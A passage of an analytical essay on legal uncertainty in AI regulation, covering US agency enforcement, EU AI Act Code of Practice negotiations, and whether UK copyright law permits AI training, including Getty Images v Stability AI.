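Enforcement followed, though not mainly against discrimination. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting a job applicant who was suing Workday, which supplies hiring software. In September 2024 the FTC announced cases against five companies in a sweep called Operation AI Comply. According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, FTC staff described three of the five as old kinds of deception about business opportunities. These cases support Khan's point, since a false promise of easy income is deceptive whether or not the seller mentions AI, but they provide little evidence about how the law applies to biased software.

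In another of the five cases, a regulator was confident about the law and then changed its mind. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged that the feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake ones, and Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering the feature. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* noted that the two Republican commissioners dissented at the time. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order and said its complaint had failed to meet the requirements of the FTC Act, although Congress had not amended the relevant section. Because Rytr settled, no judge decided which reading was right.

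The joint statement is now largely defunct. The EEOC took its AI guidance off its website on 27 January 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). The National Law Review found in March 2026 that the agency's pages on AI fairness, including its joint enforcement statements, were still missing. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the advice on complex credit models, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. The FTC seems to have kept its announcement of the statement online.

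None of this repealed a statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still prohibits discrimination in hiring, and NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Act* points out that the CFPB did not question the content of the guidance in its withdrawal notice. But President Trump ordered the EEOC to stop bringing disparate impact claims. These are claims that a practice harms one group more than others without a good business reason, even if nobody meant it to. Biased software usually discriminates in this way. Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC's Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability* explains that workers can still sue on their own and that state laws are unaffected. The government has therefore chosen to give rejected applicants less help in enforcing rights that are much the same as in 2023.

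The FTC has since used the same statute for nearly the opposite purpose. In 2023 the agency heads warned that using automated tools with discriminatory impacts may violate the FTC Act. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that a company may break the Act by steering its system's output away from what consumers expect, even to comply with a state law. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that the main target was a Colorado law which, in the FTC's view, could push companies to change correct results to avoid disparate impact. A company could perhaps satisfy both readings by telling customers what it does. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the proposal came from an order by President Trump. Critics did not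 accept that it merely described existing law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the proposal exceeded the agency's powers. The International Center for Law & Economics thought that the usual grounds on which federal law overrides state law fit poorly with the FTC Act.

### Predictable law and settled law

A point of law is settled when a statute plainly answers it or a binding court decision does. It is predictable when most competent lawyers would expect the same answer, even without a binding decision. American tax lawyers use standard terms to show how confident they are that a client's tax treatment would be upheld. "Will" means they see no real doubt, "should" means a good case with some risk, and "more likely than not" means only that the odds are better than even.

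To judge how firm the law is, lawyers first read the statute and then look for decisions on the same point. They ask which court made each decision, how similar the facts were, and whether the court finally decided the point or only let the case continue. Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday shows why these questions matter. He applied for more than 100 jobs through websites that ran on Workday's software, and employers rejected him each time. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

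The law is fairly firm when a plaintiff sues an employer. Federal guidelines adopted in 1978 require employers to justify any selection procedure that disadvantages a protected group, and they define "selection procedure" broadly enough to include screening software. A lawyer could confidently tell an employer that using such software does not excuse it from this requirement.

Mobley instead sued the supplier, Workday, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In July 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, which means roughly that he could win if he proves what he alleges. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday has disclosed that 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software, so the outcome may affect a great many people. But these are early rulings by a trial court, which other courts do not have to follow,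 and neither makes Workday liable. The EEOC's brief is not binding either, and according to TechTarget it addressed only what would follow "if" the software in fact made hiring decisions.

A careful lawyer would therefore advise a software supplier to prepare for liability but would not say that the law is settled. California has adopted regulations that extend liability to suppliers, so the law is clearer there, but not in other states. Saying in 2024 that existing law already made suppliers liable would have overstated a reasonable prediction, while saying that no law governed AI hiring would have been wrong.

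People have reasons to overstate such predictions. A publisher who admits to a one-in-five chance of losing in court can expect a developer to ask for a discount on the licence. An agency that calls the law clear makes companies more likely to settle, which leaves the agency's reading untested in court. Claiming that the law is clear can be as strategic as claiming that it is unclear, and it is especially useful to people who want to avoid a court ruling.

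In the British copyright debate, some of the people who know the law best used weaker wording than campaigners did. The Lords committee wrote that large-scale copying for training "may" be characterised as reproduction. Andres Guadamuz, an intellectual property scholar at the University of Sussex, thinks almost all AI training involves making copies, and he rejects the comparison with human learning. But he told the committee only that unauthorised copying for training is "capable of constituting infringement".

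## The view that the question should be left open

Some people accept that the law on AI is unclear but still want legislators to leave it alone. The British government took roughly this position when it put off copyright reform in March 2026, and the United States has so far left fair use to its courts. Defenders of this approach say that judges adapt old rules well, or that nobody yet knows enough to write good new ones. They less often mention that some companies benefit from vague rules.

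### Why general law might be enough

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues for relying on courts. He sees a repeated pattern in how people respond to inventions, including the printing press, comic books, elevators and chatbots. They marvel at the invention, then become afraid of it, then legislate. Members of the US Congress that sat from 2023 to early 2025 proposed more than 150 bills on AI. Dickinson thinks such laws are rarely necessary, because the general law of contract, fraud and injury already covers most of the harms people worry about. On this view, someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can sue under ordinary defamation law.

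Dickinson doubts that legislators could do better than judges, because legislators would need detailed information about a technology that changes while they debate it. Judges need less information, since they rule on a harm that has already happened and each side has a reason to bring them the facts. He also expects large companies such as Google to shape any special rules, because they have far more reason to lobby than the public does.

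Rules can also be hard to change. American agencies must follow procedures so slow and legally risky that they often issue guidance instead of updating their rules. Guidance is weak, however. After four American agencies issued the joint statement on discrimination, new officials abandoned most of it within about two years, although Congress had not changed the law.

Dickinson accepts some legislation, but only if it is "rare, modest, and general". His history shows that legislators sometimes overreact, but not how often. Elevators are an odd example for him to use, since American states still inspect them and few passengers would rather rely on lawsuits. Judges also learn only about harms that bring someone to court. If nobody can foresee what an invention might do, a judge has no facts to weigh, and elected politicians seem better placed to decide how much risk to accept.

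### The value of waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation, made a more economic argument to the White House's science office. It recommended "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products, collecting evidence, and writing specific rules later. The argument relies on option value, the economists' term for the value of being able to decide later with better information.

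In an invented example, a new medical chatbot will do either £100m of good a year or £120m of harm, with even odds, and one year of use will show which. If Parliament bans it now, the country gains and loses nothing, but learns nothing about the chatbot's effects. If Parliament allows it for a year, the expected loss for that year is £10m. Parliament can then keep the chatbot if it does good and ban it if it does harm, which is worth £50m a year on average. Over ten years, waiting a year to decide is worth £440m more on average than banning it now.

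ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a precedent. By ICLE's account, the Act let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) license commercial human spaceflight and investigate accidents, but barred it from issuing safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records, and injured people could still sue them. ICLE credits the Act with helping to create an industry of reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers.

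It is hard to know how much the Act helped the industry, because nobody can observe what the industry would have done under stricter rules. Most rockets carry satellites and cargo, so passenger safety rules would not have affected them much. The passengers also agreed to the risk after reading a warning, while a job applicant rejected by faulty screening software has usually not agreed to any such risk.

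The Act also gave companies clear notice that design rules would not come for years. Muchmore distinguishes uncertainty about what future law will require from uncertainty about how existing law applies. A pause written into a statute reduces uncertainty about future law, while a parliament that does nothing leaves companies uncertain about both. ICLE's best example of waiting is this Act, which Congress passed early and which ICLE praises for giving investors a "stable and predictable regulatory environment".

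ICLE also wants some new law now. It asks Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train AI models, and asks agencies to rewrite rules that assume a human operator. For example, an aircraft's pilot must hold a medical certificate, which makes no sense for software. To show the cost of premature rules, ICLE cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. That cost comes from the differences between state laws, which a single national statute could also reduce.

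### Who pays for the delay

The main objection to waiting is that it favours whoever is already acting. In the chatbot example, patients suffer the harm in the first year, while the company collects its revenue. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute that is sceptical of current AI regulation, Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about new applications. She does not think rules based on risk management can prevent harms that nobody can know about in advance. She may be right, but that doesn't settle who should pay for those harms.

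Waiting can also remove the option to act later, which it is meant to preserve. Suppose that after a year the chatbot turns out to be harmful, but hospitals depend on it and its maker can afford a large lobbying campaign, so Parliament is no longer willing to ban it. The expected loss of £10m then recurs every year, so waiting costs £100m over ten years, and an immediate ban would have been better. Copyright has a similar problem, because a court can order a developer to pay a novelist but cannot easily make it remove her novel from a finished model.

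Defenders of waiting reply that existing law still applies in the meantime. A company that acts while the law is unsettled is making a bet, and if it loses, it may owe compensation for everything it did during that period. The article *Competing Legal Futures* describes "commodification bets", in which companies sell AI tools before the law is settled and use contracts to protect their position. Some of these bets have ended with an outright ban on the product.

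Some people who want to protect AI developers think leaving the question open exposes them too much to lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that one bad court ruling could set the American industry back by far more than a month, at a time when every month matters. It also says that injured people tend to sue whoever has the most money. Its example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. If Manus harmed somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

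So developers bear some of the burden of waiting, but only if people can sue them. A patient who knows which software misread her scan has a chance of compensation, but an author who cannot find out whether a developer copied her book has none, and the developer has little to fear from her. The case for waiting is therefore weaker where there is an enforcement gap, as there is to a large degree in copyright.

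### Companies that prefer vague rules

Companies may want the law to stay open because vagueness is useful to them. Baker and Raskolnikov showed how this could happen in theory for a company that needs permission from a cautious regulator. Researchers had a chance to see what companies actually asked for during the drafting of an EU document on AI.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and respect copyright. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to the think tank interface, regulators of fast-moving technologies face a dilemma, because specific rules go out of date and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The Act's duties are broad, so the EU had independent experts write a voluntary Code of Practice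 to explain them in more detail.

Drafting of the EU AI Act's Code of Practice began in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* describes a first draft full of open questions and a second that was twice as long, with specific performance indicators. With each draft, participants could ask the drafters to make a duty more or less precise.

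*Regulating emerging technologies* (2026), by Ana Paula Gonzalez Torres, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University in Finland, examines when and why participants in this process wanted more or less legal certainty. Smaller firms preferred certainty, while larger and more influential AI developers often preferred uncertainty.

Economic theories of regulation predict this pattern. Working out what a vague duty requires costs a small company about as much as a large one, but the large one can spread the cost over far more sales. The large company also has lawyers and engineers who can argue with the regulator about what the duty means. Gonzalez Torres found that unequal access to information also explained some of the differences.

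Submissions from industry groups help show what the two sides wanted. The App Association (2024), which represents small software firms, asked for clear terms, templates and defined measures. After the third draft, it still complained that the Code sidelined small companies in practice. The German appliedAI Institute pointed out that European start-ups mostly build on models from large, often foreign, providers and depend on the information those providers share. A precise duty on providers to share information would help a start-up without burdening it. A start-up that asks for certainty may therefore partly be asking for stricter rules on model providers.

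Large companies wanted clarity on some questions but not others. CCIA (2024), a technology association, asked for a clear list of the risks that count as systemic. But it wanted the Code to avoid interpreting EU copyright law, and to follow international approaches where the Act left room for different ways of complying. The association later told the House of Lords that developers needed a copyright exception, but in the EU, which already had an exception with an opt-out, it preferred that the Code leave copyright law alone. It had a fair point about the drafters' role, since experts writing a voluntary code have no authority to settle what a statute means.

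Gonzalez Torres's finding and Dickinson's claim that large companies benefit from rules written for their technology can both be true, although companies that benefit from such rules might be expected to want detailed ones. Compared with having no rules, a long list of requirements may hurt small competitors most, but once an obligation exists, a large company may still prefer it to be vague. A small company might want few rules but precise ones.

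### Asymmetric legal uncertainty

Gonzalez Torres thinks the economic explanation is incomplete because it assumes that the relevant information exists and that some people have it. If a factory knows how much waste it puts into a river and the regulator does not, an inspector can take a sample. With a new AI model, the information may not exist. Nobody knows how likely the model is to cause a disaster, and there is no long record of similar models from which to work out the odds. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds, such as those in roulette.

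She calls the result asymmetric legal uncertainty. Everyone is equally ill-informed, but some participants are seen as experts, so they get to shape the account of the facts on which legal consequences depend. Suppose a provider must test its model "adequately" for systemic risks, and a regulator has to decide whether it did. The regulator needs to know what tests are possible, which ones work and what a careful provider would do, and the large developers are the obvious people to ask. Their answers are partly guesses, but the regulator may adopt them as the standard. The developers then know better than anyone else how the regulator will judge them.

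Until the law is settled, a vague duty lets a company build a product on the guess that the law will eventually permit it, and then help bring that outcome about. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) makes the related argument that the AI Act turned systemic risk into a flexible legal category without resolving the uncertainty about it.

Not everyone is equally ill-informed. A developer knows how its model did in tests that the public never saw, and a disclosure rule could reveal those results. Developers and the public are closer to equally ill-informed about what the results imply for harm in the outside world. If the developer is hiding facts, the regulator needs powers to demand them, but if nobody has the facts, it needs experts who do not work for the developer. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel that could supply some of this expertise.

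Large developers may have asked for looser wording because they wanted lighter duties rather than room to manoeuvre, and it is hard to tell which from a request to delete a performance indicator. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analysed responses to an earlier consultation on the AI Act and found that businesses tended to favour fewer mandatory requirements and more self-regulation than other groups did. If a regulator offered a precise rule that was easy to meet, a company that wanted lighter duties would accept it, but one that wanted room to manoeuvre might not.

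The study also covers a single negotiation, about duties that only a small number of companies have to meet. It cannot establish that large developers want uncertainty in other areas, such as copyright, where many of them have asked for an explicit exception. It also cannot show that vague duties benefited them, since the rules had barely come into force. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, companies had a grace period until August 2026.

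### Meta's refusal to sign

The independent experts finished the Code in July 2025. On 18 July Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced that the company would not sign it. In a statement reproduced by the legal news site Mondaq, he objected that the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to sign. Google also signed, but warned that the rules could slow innovation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

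Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is surprising, since signing the Code would have given Meta more legal certainty. Regulators generally treat a company that follows the Code as complying with the AI Act. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way to prove that it meets them. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI guide ‘leaves key questions unresolved’* (2025) reported that lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry criticised this as a "two-tier system".

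Signing also had risks. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, written while the drafting was under way, explains that the Commission considers a company's commitments under a code when it sets fines, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m. A company might therefore expect regulators to pursue first the signatories that broke their promises, and Meta could reasonably have worried about that. But Kaplan's other complaint, that the Code demanded too much, probably explains more of Meta's decision, since it concerns the content of the rules.

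The timing also counts against uncertainty as Meta's main reason for not signing. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, point out that Meta announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final. They favour a strict Code and argue that companies used the threat of not signing to weaken it. But Meta had seen two drafts by February and may have concluded that the final version would be no better.

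Meta's refusal to sign fits the finding that large developers often prefer uncertainty, but it is weak evidence because other companies of similar size signed. Some of those companies may have signed because the final text was loose enough for them. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, as saying that model providers had "obtained important concessions". A company that preferred vague rules during drafting could therefore have either signed or refused.

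Other businesses, including Airbus, the bank BNP Paribas and the French AI developer Mistral, complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" regulation and asked the EU to postpone the rules for two years. The Commission refused. Postponement would have given companies more time to prepare without making any of the rules clearer.

Officials can benefit from vague wording too. The AI Act lets the Commission give a code "general validity" without defining the term. This might make the GPAI Code binding on companies that never signed it, or only extend its effect across the EU. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code* considers both readings defensible and notes that the Commission had postponed choosing between them. Until it chose, companies considering not signing had to take into account that the Code might bind them anyway.

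### What vague rules are good for

Vague rules can be better for society than precise ones. A precise limit allows every act below it and stops every act above it, however much or little the company would gain. If nobody is sure where the limit lies, acts on either side of it may or may not be punished. Companies then give up harmful acts that were barely worth doing and go ahead with a few that are worth a great deal to them. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (2016) shows in a theoretical model that this can raise total welfare. But that total includes company profits, so the people harmed may be worse off.

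Vague duties can also help regulators find out what the rules should be. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under an authority's supervision. For example, the Act requires hiring software to be appropriately accurate but doesn't set a minimum figure. In a sandbox, a company could test its software on past applications, show the authority where it makes mistakes, and discuss which mistakes are acceptable before using it on real applicants.

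In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) use Coleman's bathtub, a diagram named after the sociologist James Coleman, to explain how such trials could improve the law. The law at the top puts pressure on companies at the bottom, which have to work out what it means in practice. Companies compare their experience with one another and with the authorities. Standards bodies, national regulators and the EU's AI Office then collect the results and pass them to the European Commission, which can issue more detailed rules or propose changes to the Act.

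If the Act had fixed an accuracy figure at the start, companies would have aimed for it and had less reason to ask whether it was the right one. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore consider some legal uncertainty, within reasonable bounds, necessary for learning. They want legal certainty in the long run but object to fixing the details too early. Their position differs from simply leaving the law open, because it requires somebody to run the trials, record the results and eventually change the rules.

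They argue from theory and do not measure whether any sandbox has improved a rule. Their argument also relies on the AI Office to do all of the following: advise companies, enforce the rules on general-purpose models and report what it has learned to the Commission, of which it is a part. If large developers choose the tests and explain the results, a sandbox could reproduce the problem that Gonzalez Torres describes. Authorities could reduce that risk by choosing some of the tests themselves and letting outside researchers check the records.

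Sandboxes suit questions that a trial can help answer, such as how often hiring software may wrongly reject a good candidate. They are much less useful for deciding whether developers should pay novelists, because the two sides would still disagree however many tests succeeded.

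## Does UK copyright law leave AI training in doubt?

British governments have been trying to settle the rules on AI and copyright since 2021. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, ministers proposed in 2022 to let anyone mine copyright works for any purpose without permission, then dropped the idea. They instead asked a working group of developers and copyright owners to agree a voluntary code, but it could not. A new government began again in December 2024 and gave legal uncertainty as a main reason for changing the law.

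### Two descriptions of the law in one paper

In the foreword to the UK government's 2024 consultation paper, ministers blamed legal uncertainty for lost investment. A few paragraphs later, the paper states the fairly simple rule that anyone who copies works for AI training needs the owners' permission "unless an exception applies".

The two passages are consistent only if people cannot tell whether an exception applies, so the government's case depended on how unclear the exceptions were. The paper reported that some developers think existing exceptions cover training in the UK, and that copyright owners disagree. But officials listed only two points of law they might clarify. One was whether the temporary-copies exception covers the training of generative AI, which they wrote was "not clear". The other was the status of models trained abroad and used in Britain. They asked whether the exception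 for non-commercial research was still "fit for purpose", which is a question about what the law should be.

The paper also presented a complaint from AI firms as fact. In one paragraph officials reported that the firms had "raised concerns" about a lack of clarity. In the next they wrote that the lack of clarity "means that leading AI developers do not train their models in the UK", but gave no evidence there that this was the reason.

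They added that these developers train in places with "clearer or more permissive rules". A firm might move to such a place to avoid uncertainty or to avoid the law itself, and the paper's account of other countries suggests the second. Officials warned that if Britain required licences in all cases it would lose out to the EU and the United States, which had no "such restrictive laws". They also acknowledged "some uncertainty" about how the EU's opt-out works, and said that owners might need expensive litigation to establish their rights under a fair use rule like America's. On this account, neither the EU nor the United States has clearer rules than Britain.

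### What a British developer may copy

Suppose a company in Leeds wants to train a model that writes travel guides, but has no licences for the guidebooks and articles it plans to use.

The company first downloads the guidebooks to a server in Leeds. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, storing a work by any means counts as copying it, so the company has copied every guidebook in full, whatever its model later does with them. No British court has ruled on such a case, but a competent lawyer would advise that the download infringes copyright unless an exception applies. Because that advice is fairly predictable, the law here is unfavourable to the company rather than unclear.

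Next, the company converts the text into numbers that a computer can process. Officials wrote in 2026 that a converted work is still a copy if it keeps the author's creative expression. They gave the example of a cartoon mouse. Any cartoon mouse has ears and whiskers, but the artist's creativity lies in how she shapes and combines them, and a heavily compressed image that keeps those choices is still a copy of her drawing. Converted text is probably a copy too, because each word or part of a word gets a number, and anyone with the key can turn the numbers back into the guidebook. It is an open question whether compressed images keep enough of the original. The answer rarely matters, though, because a developer that downloaded the images in Britain without a licence has probably infringed copyright already.

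The company might rely on the temporary-copies exception, but that covers only transient or incidental copies. The company keeps the guidebooks on its server for months and may use them again for its next model. The copies must also have no independent economic significance, which is hard to argue for a training set when other firms sell licences for such collections. Hayleigh Bosher, a law lecturer at Brunel University, told the Lords committee that large-scale training of generative models does not meet the exception's conditions. The British Copyright Council, which represents copyright owners, said the same about commercial web crawling and building training databases. The exception has a better chance of covering copies held briefly in a computer's memory during training, though that is an open question. Even if the exception covers those copies, it would not excuse the download.

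The exception for research does not cover a company that trains a model to sell it. The law is less clear when a university trains a model for research and later founds a company to sell it. The exception applies only if non-commercial research was the sole purpose of the copying, and people may disagree about what the purpose was. RELX, which publishes academic journals, asked the government for guidance to "make it clearer" that anyone commercialising such a model needs licences first. RELX would gain from a strict reading, so its request suggests that even some copyright owners see room for doubt.

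Google and Microsoft told the Lords committee that the line between commercial and non-commercial work is getting harder to draw, because universities, public bodies and companies develop advanced AI together. CREATe, the Glasgow copyright research centre, thought the exception for non-commercial research made research in the UK "risky" and proposed extending it to all research and development before a product reaches the market. The News Media Association, which represents newspapers, called the obstacle to such partnerships a "feature, not a bug". It argued that the extension would let companies train without permission just when copyright owners have most bargaining power, and that nobody had defined "market entry". The committee sided with the newspapers on policy, but their argument does not make the existing exception any easier to apply to a university that changes its plans.

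The Leeds company could instead rent servers in Virginia and do all its copying there. Officials had no doubt in 2024 that this would put the copying outside British law. A British travel writer could at best sue in America, where courts are still working out the scope of the fair use defence, and she would first have to find out that the company had copied her book.

Most British developers instead usually fine-tune a model that an American or Chinese company has trained, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection. The UK government noted in March 2026 that British firms are less able to do this work abroad, so UK law may matter more at this stage. If the Leeds company fine-tunes an American model on 500 guidebooks at its own office, it needs a licence for each one. It can realistically ask for 500 licences, but a developer using billions of web pages can't realistically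 ask for a licence for every page. The same rule applies to an AI assistant that looks up information before answering, if it saves copies of web pages on a computer in Britain. Some of this copying needs no express licence. For example, a person who emails a company probably gives it implied permission to store and search the email.

| Act | Answer under UK law | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading works in the UK to train a commercial model | Infringes copyright without a licence | Unfavourable law for developers |
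| Compressing downloaded images before training | Depends on whether the artist's expression survives | Open question |
| Holding copies in memory for a moment during training | The temporary-copies exception might apply | Open question |
| Selling a model that a university trained for research | Depends on the purpose of the original copying | Open question in some cases |
| Training abroad | UK law does not apply to the copying | Enforcement gap for owners |
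| Supplying a foreign-trained model in the UK | Infringes only if the model contains copies, according to the High Court | Open question, on appeal |

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty's case might have produced a ruling on training, but Getty dropped its training claim before the trial ended. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty also dropped its claim about the images that Stable Diffusion produced. Dropping these claims also ended Getty's claim about its database rights. The only copyright claim left was for secondary infringement, which makes people liable for importing, possessing or dealing in infringing copies only if they knew or had reason to believe that the copies infringed.

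Parliament wrote these rules with physical goods in mind. Without them, a pirate publisher could print novels in Calais, where British copyright does not apply, and sell them in Dover. The 1988 Act therefore treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, had to decide whether this rule covers an AI model. She first held that an "article" need not be a physical object. For example, she accepted that a copy can exist in cloud storage, according to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*. Getty won on this point, which matters for software generally.

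Getty lost on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argued that the finished model was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion's internal numbers contained any of Getty's photographs, although they were adjusted in response to them.

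Suppose a painter in Paris photocopies a hundred of Getty's photographs without permission, studies them, shreds the photocopies and paints a landscape that reproduces none of the photographs. On Getty's reading, anyone who knowingly imports the painting into Britain may infringe copyright, because the painter made infringing copies while producing it. On the judge's reading, importing the painting would not infringe copyright, because it is not a copy of any photograph.

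The judge's reading fits the ordinary meaning of "copy" better, but Getty's fits the purpose of the rule better, since a developer can now copy photographs abroad and sell the benefit of that copying in Britain, much like the publisher in Calais. However, Getty's reading could also cover a very large number of products. Officials expected that if models had to meet UK copyright standards wherever they were trained, some developers might withdraw them from Britain, and the start-ups that build on those models would suffer.

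The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. A developer could still be liable for supplying a model that stores or reproduces copyright works, and within days a German court found that a model had memorised song lyrics. The UK court also did not decide whether training in Britain infringes copyright. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge had her order state that Getty had withdrawn that claim and the court had not ruled on it. Presumably she wanted to stop either side from claiming otherwise.

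The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software (Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2025). Pinsent Masons reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear Getty's case.

The appeal could indirectly affect the question that Getty dropped. The rule on imported articles depends on whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright. If the appeal court accepts Getty's reading, a court may have to decide whether training in the UK would have been lawful, even though the training happened elsewhere. If it upholds the judge's reading, no court will have to answer that question until a copyright owner sues a developer that trained in the UK. Large developers train elsewhere, and a small one that fine-tunes a model in the UK may not have enough money to justify a lawsuit. The question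 could therefore stay open for years even if most lawyers would give the same answer.

### Whether training is copying or learning

The Lords committee heard 21 witnesses and published its report on 6 March 2026. Witnesses from the creative industries all agreed that the law was clear. Technology companies said little about the detail of the exceptions and mostly argued that training is not the kind of copying that copyright regulates.

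One argument was that no single work matters. Google told the committee that a model depends on the whole collection and could do without any one work. Matthew Sinclair of the CCIA, a technology trade association, put the contribution of any one item at "in effect, zero". This may be true, and it might mean that the owner of one photograph could charge very little for it. But the legal question is how much of the work the developer copied, and a developer that downloads a photograph copies all of it. A music streaming service could drop almost any song in its catalogue without losing a subscriber, but it still needs permission to stream the song.

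Roxanne Carter of Google said that AI systems aim to "produce wholly new content" and do not work as databases of the material they trained on. The committee pointed out that several Google products, including the AI summaries in its search engine, retrieve specific web pages and summarise them. That is a good reply about those products, but it does not apply to a model that retrieves nothing. The better reply is that a new output does not make the earlier copying lawful. Even if the Leeds company's travel guides were entirely original, the company would still have downloaded other people's guidebooks.

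The comparison with human learning is harder to dismiss. Andres Guadamuz, a copyright scholar at Sussex, acknowledged its "intuitive appeal", since nobody says a novelist infringes copyright by reading other novels and being influenced by them. But he thought the industrial scale of training set it apart from anything people do. The US Copyright Office, which the committee cited, objected more precisely that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while a developer starts by making perfect copies. This objection seems right, because the comparison applies only to what happens after the copying. A novelist who photocopied a whole library to study at home would also infringe copyright, however much she learned from it. Bosher went further and called words such as "learning" and "memorisation" "misleading metaphorical rhetoric".

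The scholars agreed less about the exceptions than about the copying. Bosher was confident that neither exception covers the training of large commercial models. CREATe told the government that the research exception "can be interpreted as permitting certain AI training activities" but leaves uncertainties at every stage of AI research and development. The committee listed CREATe and Guadamuz among the witnesses who echoed the government's point that some developers choose to train in countries with clearer or more permissive rules. Neither sells AI models, so their evidence supports the government's claim better than the developers' own complaints do. But it supports a narrower claim than the one in the 2024 foreword, because CREATe was mostly worried about researchers.

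The committee wrote that the copyright framework was not outdated or in need of reform, but it also called the law's application to AI "a technically complex and contested area".

The committee did want a new law in one area. Copyright protects particular works but not an artist's style, so a system that imitates a singer's voice without reproducing any of her songs usually does not infringe it. The committee described an AI project that cloned the vocal style of Holding Absence, a Welsh rock band, and drew millions of streams within months, partly from listeners who believed they were hearing the band. Nobody claimed that copyright law was unclear about style, but it gave creators less than they wanted, and the committee recommended new rights against digital replicas and harmful imitations. Creators, like developers, ask for legislation when a clear rule goes against them, and in this case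 they said so openly.

### What became of the opt-out

While the consultation was still open, the dispute moved to Parliament. Baroness Kidron proposed amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill that would have made developers disclose which copyright works they had used. More than 400 people from the creative industries supported the amendments in a letter to the prime minister. A group of AI founders, investors and academics replied that they seriously threatened Britain's chances of leading in AI. Sir Chris Bryant, then a minister, told MPs that he wanted transparency too but that a bill about data was the wrong place for it.

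Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in 2025 without the amendments. As a compromise, the Act required ministers to produce two documents by mid-March 2026, an economic assessment of each option in the consultation (section 135) and a report on the use of copyright works in AI, including disclosure, licensing and enforcement (section 136). Section 137 required a progress statement three months earlier.

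The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) contained the first count of responses. It covered only replies to the government's online survey, while the final report in March also included preferences sent by email. About 80 officials had read all the responses for the first count without using AI.

| Option | Online responses, December 2025 | All responses, March 2026 |
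|---|---|---|
| 0: Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1: Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest, no percentage given |
| 3: Exception with an opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% | 3% |

The final count was 11,520 responses, including 1,410 emails. If each percentage is a share of all the responses counted, roughly equal numbers of emails supported options 0 and 1, with more than 400 for each. The emails account for most of the rise in support for leaving the law as it is.

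Most respondents came from the creative side, and more than 3,000 responses used template letters or answers that campaigners had circulated, so these figures do not measure public opinion. Most of the technology companies that responded preferred some kind of exception. The figures also do not show whether the law was clear, since a musician who wants to be paid may choose option 1 without any view on what the 1988 Act means.

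The figures do show little demand for the government's solution. The difference between options 0 and 1 was also smaller than their names suggest. Many people who chose option 1 were content with the existing rules on copying and wanted the government to make them easier to enforce, mainly by requiring developers to disclose their training data. They wanted this transparency without the exception that the government had proposed in return.

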